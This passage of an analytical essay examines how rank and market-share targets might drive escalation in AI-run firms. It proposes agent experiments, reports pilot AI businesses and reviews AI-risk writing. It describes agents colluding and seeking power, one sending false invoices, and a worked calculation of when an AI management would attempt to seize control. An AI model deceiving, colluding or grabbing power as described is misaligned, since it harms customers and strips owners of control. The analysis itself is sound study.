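| Rival's behaviour | Spending by an agent that wants 60% | Spending by an agent that wants the greatest lead |
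|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 for good, and the agent knows it | 150 | 1,000 |
| Stays at 100 now, but may jump once to 150 before the agent can react | 225, if it wants to be sure | 1,000 |
| Raises its own spending to regain 60% whenever it falls short | 150, then 337.5, then 759, then too little money to continue | 1,000 |

Both groups soon spend most of their money against a responsive rival, so an observer who saw only the totals could easily confuse them. Their spending against the frozen rival distinguishes them. If agents with the 60% target also spent 1,000 against the frozen rival, the cause would be how they interpret targets.

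The agents must also believe that the rival is frozen, because an agent that doubts this may reasonably keep a safety margin. Researchers could ask each agent to predict the rival's next move before it spends anything. If it predicts no change and still spends 225, caution can't explain the extra 75.

The same comparison would be possible in Vending-Bench if the rivals closed their businesses and their balances stayed fixed. Fixing only their prices wouldn't freeze the ranking, because they would keep selling and their balances would keep rising. Suppose the rivals have closed, and an agent leads by $400 with 100 days left and pays a fee of $2 a day. It could stop selling and still finish first by $200. A test should let the agent close its machine or move to another task at that point, and record whether it does.

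Researchers could also test whether agents raise their own targets by asking an agent that has finished first to write the next year's instruction. If it asks for a larger lead when no rival has improved, the agent itself has started a target ratchet. If it repeats the original instruction, any later increase would have to come from the people in charge of it or from a later agent.

The design should also include small changes in wording. A prompt writer may use "finish first" and "win" to mean the same thing, but an agent might treat "win" as a request for the widest possible margin. Half the prompts could state that a larger lead has no value, while the others omit this. Threats of shutdown and phrases such as "whatever it takes" should appear only in separate versions, so that their effects can be distinguished from those of the target.

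The experiment would also need many more runs than the Arena has had. If an agent stopped at 150 in five runs out of five, the chance of its going further in another run could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. That upper limit would fall to 22% after twelve such runs and to just under 5% after sixty.

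## Which causes would operate in organizations run by AI

An agent in the missing experiment would have one budget and one instruction. An *AI-run organization* is a firm or agency in which AI systems make most operating and strategic decisions, whoever owns it. Such an organization also has to hire people, sign leases and divide work among many agents. A few small ones exist in late 2026, and nearly all lose money.

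### AI-run businesses in late 2026

Andon Labs runs Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and snacks. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna's only directive was to turn that money into a profitable business. After four months the shop was down $62,000. Rent for that period comes to $30,000, so the shop would probably have lost money even without paying rent.

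It is unclear how much of the shop Luna runs. Luna told Sherwood News that it makes the strategic decisions and is in effect the chief executive. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website written in Luna's voice, Luna made orders and schedule changes that no human approved, and turned to a human board when a checkout tool broke. An agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence. One employee said that she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the policy it wrote.

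Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, run by Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini. Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself (Landymore 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Mona found suppliers and secured permits, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By May the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of its $21,000 budget (Daily Sabah, *Meet Mona*). In November it was still making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

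In September Andon Labs began offering Pion, the platform behind these businesses, to outsiders. The owner sets a general direction, and a supervising agent called Andonos assigns tasks to the other agents and makes sure they follow that direction. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian news report, says the projects on Pion still lose money. But *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, which includes a French translation of the company's announcement, says that by the end of 2025 the best models could run a real vending machine at a profit.

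In the largest comparison so far, which began on 30 November 2026, three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours without human help. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports the result of each business.

| Model's developer | Sales, all five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | $89 |
| Anthropic | 11 | $203 |
| Google | 1 | $256 |

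*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by average profit without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. When every rival is losing money, a target of ranking first by profit can therefore reward doing nothing, the opposite of insatiable striving.

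None of these businesses has a market position worth defending, so they can't show how an AI-run market leader would behave. They do give some evidence about how agents handle costs, instructions and staff.

### Faster rivals

When A and B both want 60% of a market, each move requires spending 1.5 times what the rival spends. If B starts at 100 and each firm can spend at most 1,000, the race ends when the sixth move would require 1,139. This takes half a year if the firms revise their budgets once a month, but six hours if AI managers revise them every hour. The number of moves and the amount the firms end up spending are the same at either speed, but the faster race could be over before the owners next look at the accounts.

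When firms want profit, quick responses from rivals can keep a race from starting. In the hypothetical drinks market with three sellers, one that cuts its price by a cent earns an extra $127 a day until the others match it, and then a dollar a day less than before. If the others take a day to respond, the cut becomes a net loss after four months. If they take a minute, the seller gains nine cents and then loses a dollar every day. In a related result, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) reports that simulated pricing algorithms learned, without communicating, to punish anyone who undercut them and to keep prices high, so customers paid more than they would have if the sellers had competed.

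A firm that must hold 60% of the market can't accept a truce at equal prices, because that would leave it with only a third. Fast responses therefore weaken rivalry between profit seekers but speed it up between firms with incompatible share targets.

Rivals should also learn sooner that a firm has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms developing a dangerous technology, the benefit of faster news depends on how quickly other events happen. Suppose AI cuts the average delay in the news from two years to six months, but faster development also cuts the expected time to a disaster from one year to three months. The news still takes twice as long as the disaster, so the firms have gained little. Quick detection helps most where a stop is easy to see, as when a price no longer falls, or where outside auditors can inspect a firm's records. It helps less with research done in secret.

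### Better forecasts and thinner margins

An AI-run firm may forecast its rivals better and so need a smaller safety margin. When the yearly change in its lead had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, A needed a 31-point lead for a 95% chance of staying first for ten years. If better forecasts halve the part of that change A can't foresee, a 15.5-point lead is enough. But rivals run by AI may also build capacity faster. If one year then brings as much change as four years did before, the standard deviation doubles back to 5 points and A needs a 31-point lead again.

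How quickly A can respond probably matters more than how well it can forecast. Suppose A wants a 95% chance of staying ahead throughout one year. It needs a lead of 9.8 points if it builds the lead in January and leaves it alone, 6.2 if it restores the lead every quarter, and 2.3 if it restores the lead every week. An AI manager that watches the market constantly could therefore be as safe as a human one while holding a quarter of the lead, as long as it can get money and stock at short notice.

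This works when A's lead changes in small steps, but not when a rival's invention takes half of A's customers overnight. If AI makes such inventions more common, A would do better to keep cash or invest in several technologies than to buy more market share.

### Confidence levels and who pays

A human manager who is cautious gives up her own evenings and perhaps her bonus. An AI manager counts only the costs that its mandate or training leads it to count. In an earlier example, staying first for ten years was worth 1,000 to A and each point of lead cost 2, so A did best with a lead of about 40 points. If the manager counts only a tenth of that cost, the best lead rises to about 53 points. If it counts none of the cost, a larger lead is always better.

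Agents may overlook the cost of their own computing. In a trial by a company called Bottleneck Labs, seven models each received $300 and a computer, with the instruction to make as much money as possible. The company's *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that in 72 hours they earned nothing and spent about $360 on transactions, while running the models cost around $2,800, more than the $2,100 they had been given in total. If someone else pays for the audits, an agent that audits its market share every hour is in the same position as Bostrom's paperclip maker.

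A mandate that sets the confidence level and charges the agent for everything it uses makes this cause much weaker. The instructions would fit on a page, which is shorter than most employment contracts. But the agent would also have to keep them in mind for years, and Luna lost track of a lateness policy within months.

### Who raises the target

On Pion, people set the direction, so a target ratchet would still start with them. They may have less reason than owners of ordinary firms to avoid raising targets. Weitzman's sales manager limits her effort to keep her next target low, but an agent that cares only about this year's result has no reason to do so, and its owners can raise the target after every success without reducing its effort. But an agent that expects to run the firm for many years might learn to finish just above its target, as human managers do.

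The AI management may also have to set targets itself. Luna's directive included no sales figure, profit or date, so Luna has to choose any such number. An agent that reviews its target every week can raise it 52 times in a year, compared with once for a board that reviews its target annually. Owners can prevent this by keeping the target in a record that the agent can read but not change. They would also have to keep the agent from defining the market, since redefining it can raise the target without changing its wording, as happened when Jack Welch ordered General Electric's managers to redefine their markets.

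### Whether AI managers take it easy

Bertrand and Mullainathan found that many managers who were better protected from takeovers avoided difficult decisions and paid their workers more. An AI manager doesn't get tired and has no free time to protect, so the desire to avoid difficult work might no longer limit expansion.

The pilots don't yet support this, because their agents behaved in ways that would make a human manager seem to want a quiet life. Almost every agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial chose to sleep most of the time, and one called Muse slept more than 40 hours in a row. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna responded each time with some version of "no worries".

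Other explanations are more likely. The sleeping agents may have been waiting for replies or have run out of ideas, and Luna's leniency may come from training that makes models agreeable. These agents also weren't satisfied in the way a firm with 60% is, because an agent told to earn as much as possible hasn't met its target if it sleeps through the trial with no revenue. The group wasn't harmless even though some agents were idle. Another agent in the same trial, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done.

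Owners pay for work, so they and the developers have a strong reason to train this idleness out. Relying on it as a lasting restraint would be unwise.

### Goals and competition in the AI literature

Writers on AI risk have described several ways AI-run organizations might expand without limit. They disagree about whether the cause would be the AI systems' goals or competition between the systems.

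Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, imagines software that can do managers' jobs. Companies that adopt it make decisions and deals faster, and the others fall behind. The automated companies come to trade mainly with one another, forming what he calls a *production web*, and each loosely aims to maximize production in its sector. Eventually they use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water, and by then people depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

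Critch blames the process more than any one company. He calls it agent-agnostic because if one company held back, others would do what it declined to do. His claim is much more plausible for crowded markets than for a contest between two firms. If A and B both want 60% of a market, replacing B with a firm that wants 30% ends the race. But if ten firms each want 20%, their targets add up to 200%, and replacing one of them with a firm that is content with 5% only lowers the total to 185%. The race ends only once seven of the ten are content with 5%, which brings the total to 95%.

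His companies' goals also matter. Competition explains why companies in the story hand their management over to software, but a company would keep expanding even if its rivals stopped only if it had an open-ended goal, such as producing as much as possible.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the story also depends on AI systems that don't do what their owners want. He argued that owners don't want to run out of drinking water, and that systems that served them well would warn them and help them reach agreements to prevent it. This seems right for harms that owners suffer themselves and can end by agreeing with a few others. If thousands of owners would have to agree, each could have an AI system that advised them well and still expect the others to keep causing the harm.

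Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, emphasizes competition even more. Selection requires variation, a way to pass traits from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions as companies copy the versions that work best and drop the rest. Systems that gain resources and influence would then spread, even if no developer intended it. Even if an individual system had a satiable goal, the population would still shift toward systems that expand.

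Alchian's point about contented firms also applies here. Selection removes them only where expanding firms take something they need. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object on other grounds in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people decide which animals breed and often choose docile ones. Even fierce competition needn't favour selfish systems if customers want obedient ones. They agree that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

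The vending machine experiments offer a small test of domestication. Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessors because Anthropic had changed its training in response to Andon Labs' findings, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*. So a developer selected against dishonesty even though it might have helped its model win. But some of the newest models still collude and seek power. Developers can train models for restraint, but they have to find the bad behaviour first and keep selecting against it in each new model.

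*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, focuses more on what keeps institutions useful to people than on the traits of AI systems. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, who then have less power to regulate those companies. Competition drives this process, because firms and states that keep people in roles where they are slower or cost more than AI fall behind their rivals.

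This argument matters for rank targets because changing them has depended on people. At General Motors, Volkswagen and Toyota, people replaced the targets when a crisis showed that the old ones had become harmful. If owners and governments lose the knowledge or the power to step in, a target that causes a race may stay in force long after anyone wants it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that this would happen if developers could make AI systems do what their owners intend at little extra cost. Owners could then ask the systems to look after their interests, including their long-term control. He worries more that a few people would use such systems to seize power. His argument applies well to the owner of A, who could earn more by giving up the 60% target on her adviser's recommendation. It applies less well when slowing down would bankrupt a firm, because the owner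 then needs an agreement with her competitors as well as good advice. It also leaves out people who own nothing and have relied on their work for influence.

Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would seek resources and protect themselves. In *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks* (2010), Carl Shulman asked when such a system would turn against people rather than cooperate with them. That depends on how much of its goal it can expect to achieve by cooperating, how much more it would achieve by taking control, and how likely an attempt is to succeed.

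Suppose A's AI management has a 90% chance of staying first by lawful means, and a failed attempt to seize control would get it shut down. If its only target is first place, an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%. If it instead wants the greatest possible lead, and expects a lead of 20 points by lawful means or 100 points by taking control, an attempt is worthwhile at any chance above 20%. A satiable target therefore makes the system much less willing to take the risk. Competition can make it more willing, because if rivals cut A's lawful chance of staying first to 30%, a system that wants only first place would make the attempt at any chance above 30%.

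In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow tests the assumption behind this argument by asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged and keep more choices open, but would have no general tendency to acquire resources. He concludes that the case for catastrophe is weak. His result is less reassuring for organizations with rank targets, because nobody picks those at random. An organization that wants to leave less to chance also has a reason to want a safety margin, and in a market where one firm's gain in share is another's loss, it gets that margin by taking share from rivals.

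### Three units and three margins

An organization can also expand even if none of its agents wants power. The AI businesses already divide their work. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive and sub-agents that handle procurement, customer communications and logistics. In a larger company, each unit might have its own rank target.

Suppose A sells in three regions of equal size, North, South and West, and B spends 100 in each. A's headquarters wants a 95% chance that A's combined sales will stay ahead of B's all year. It puts an agent in charge of each region and tells each one to ensure a 95% chance of staying first there. Each region's lead has a yearly standard deviation of 5 points, so each agent needs a lead of 9.8 points and spends 122 to get it.

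If the regions' luck is independent, a bad year in North will often coincide with a better one in South. The standard deviation of the combined lead is then only 5/√3, or 2.9 points, so an average lead of 5.7 points gives headquarters the safety it wants.

| Region | A's spending with no margin | With a margin in each unit | With one shared margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | just over 100 | 122 | 112 |
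| South | just over 100 | 122 | 112 |
| West | just over 100 | 122 | 112 |
| Total | just over 300 | 365 | 336 |

The separate margins cost about 65, compared with 36 for a shared one. Every agent would pass the frozen-rival test, and every budget request is reasonable. If the lead agent adds a 10% reserve in case the units have underestimated their needs, the total rises to 402. Nobody at either company has asked for more than first place, but B's regional agents then respond, and spending in each region grows by about 48% every two moves if they want the same margin.

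Sharing a margin helps less if the same AI model runs every unit. The three agents may misread the market in the same way at the same time. If their errors coincide completely, headquarters needs the full 9.8 points in each region.

Requiring first place in every region makes the problem worse. If each agent has an independent 95% chance of leading its region, the chance of leading in all three is only 86%. To raise that to 95%, each agent would need a lead of about 12 points, and total spending would be 381. With more units, each would need a larger lead. Headquarters can avoid most of this by setting one target for the whole company and holding one reserve that any unit can draw on.

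### Two mandates compared

An owner might tell an AI-run firm to "be the market leader". She could instead tell it to "be first by regional sales at each year end with 90% probability, within a fixed budget".

| Point | "Be the market leader" | The year-end mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Sales, profit or technology | Sales |
| Market | The agent can redraw it | One region |
| Level | May mean the widest possible lead | One sale more than the next firm |
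| Date | Always, with no end | Once a year, with no final year |
| Confidence | As close to certain as possible | 90% |
| Cost | Whatever the firm can raise | Up to the budget |

With one region, a standard deviation of 5 points and B spending 100, A needs a lead of 6.4 points at the start of the year to meet the year-end mandate, which it gets by spending 114. To lead throughout the year with the same probability, A would need to start 8.2 points ahead. Once A has spent 114, the mandate gives it no reason to seek a larger lead or greater certainty, and the budget stops any escalation.

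With a 90% chance of finishing first each year, an agent that starts each year with the same 6.4-point lead should expect to miss first place about once in ten years, so a single miss is no reason to want a larger margin. Unless the mandate adds "each year taken separately", the agent might take it to mean a 90% chance of being first at every year end. That reading would require, for ten years, a lead of about 11.5 points at the start of each year and spending of 126. Because the mandate has no final year, no fixed lead would be enough forever.

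Several causes remain. Owners can raise the budget or the confidence level after a good year, and so can the AI management if it has permission to edit its mandate. A fixed budget limits only what the agent pays for. Lying to suppliers, forming a cartel or making a rival dependent on its stock may cost almost nothing, and an agent short of money has more reason to try them, so the mandate needs separate rules of conduct. It should also specify whether the budget includes borrowed money, the firm's own sales revenue and the agent's computing costs, and what the agent should do when the budget won't buy a 90% chance of meeting the target. If B raises its spending to 150, for example, A would need 171. With a budget of 130, A's agent should report that it can't meet the target rather than look for some other way to meet it.

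Organizations run by AI would also still respond to their rivals. Two firms can't each have a 90% chance of being first in the same region, since their chances can't add up to more than 100%. Suppose A and B both have this mandate and a budget of 130, and B starts by spending 100. A raises its spending to 114, and B responds by raising its own to 129. A would then need to spend 147, which it can't afford. If both then spend what they have left, they finish at 130 each with an even chance of being first, and neither can spend more until its owner raises its budget.
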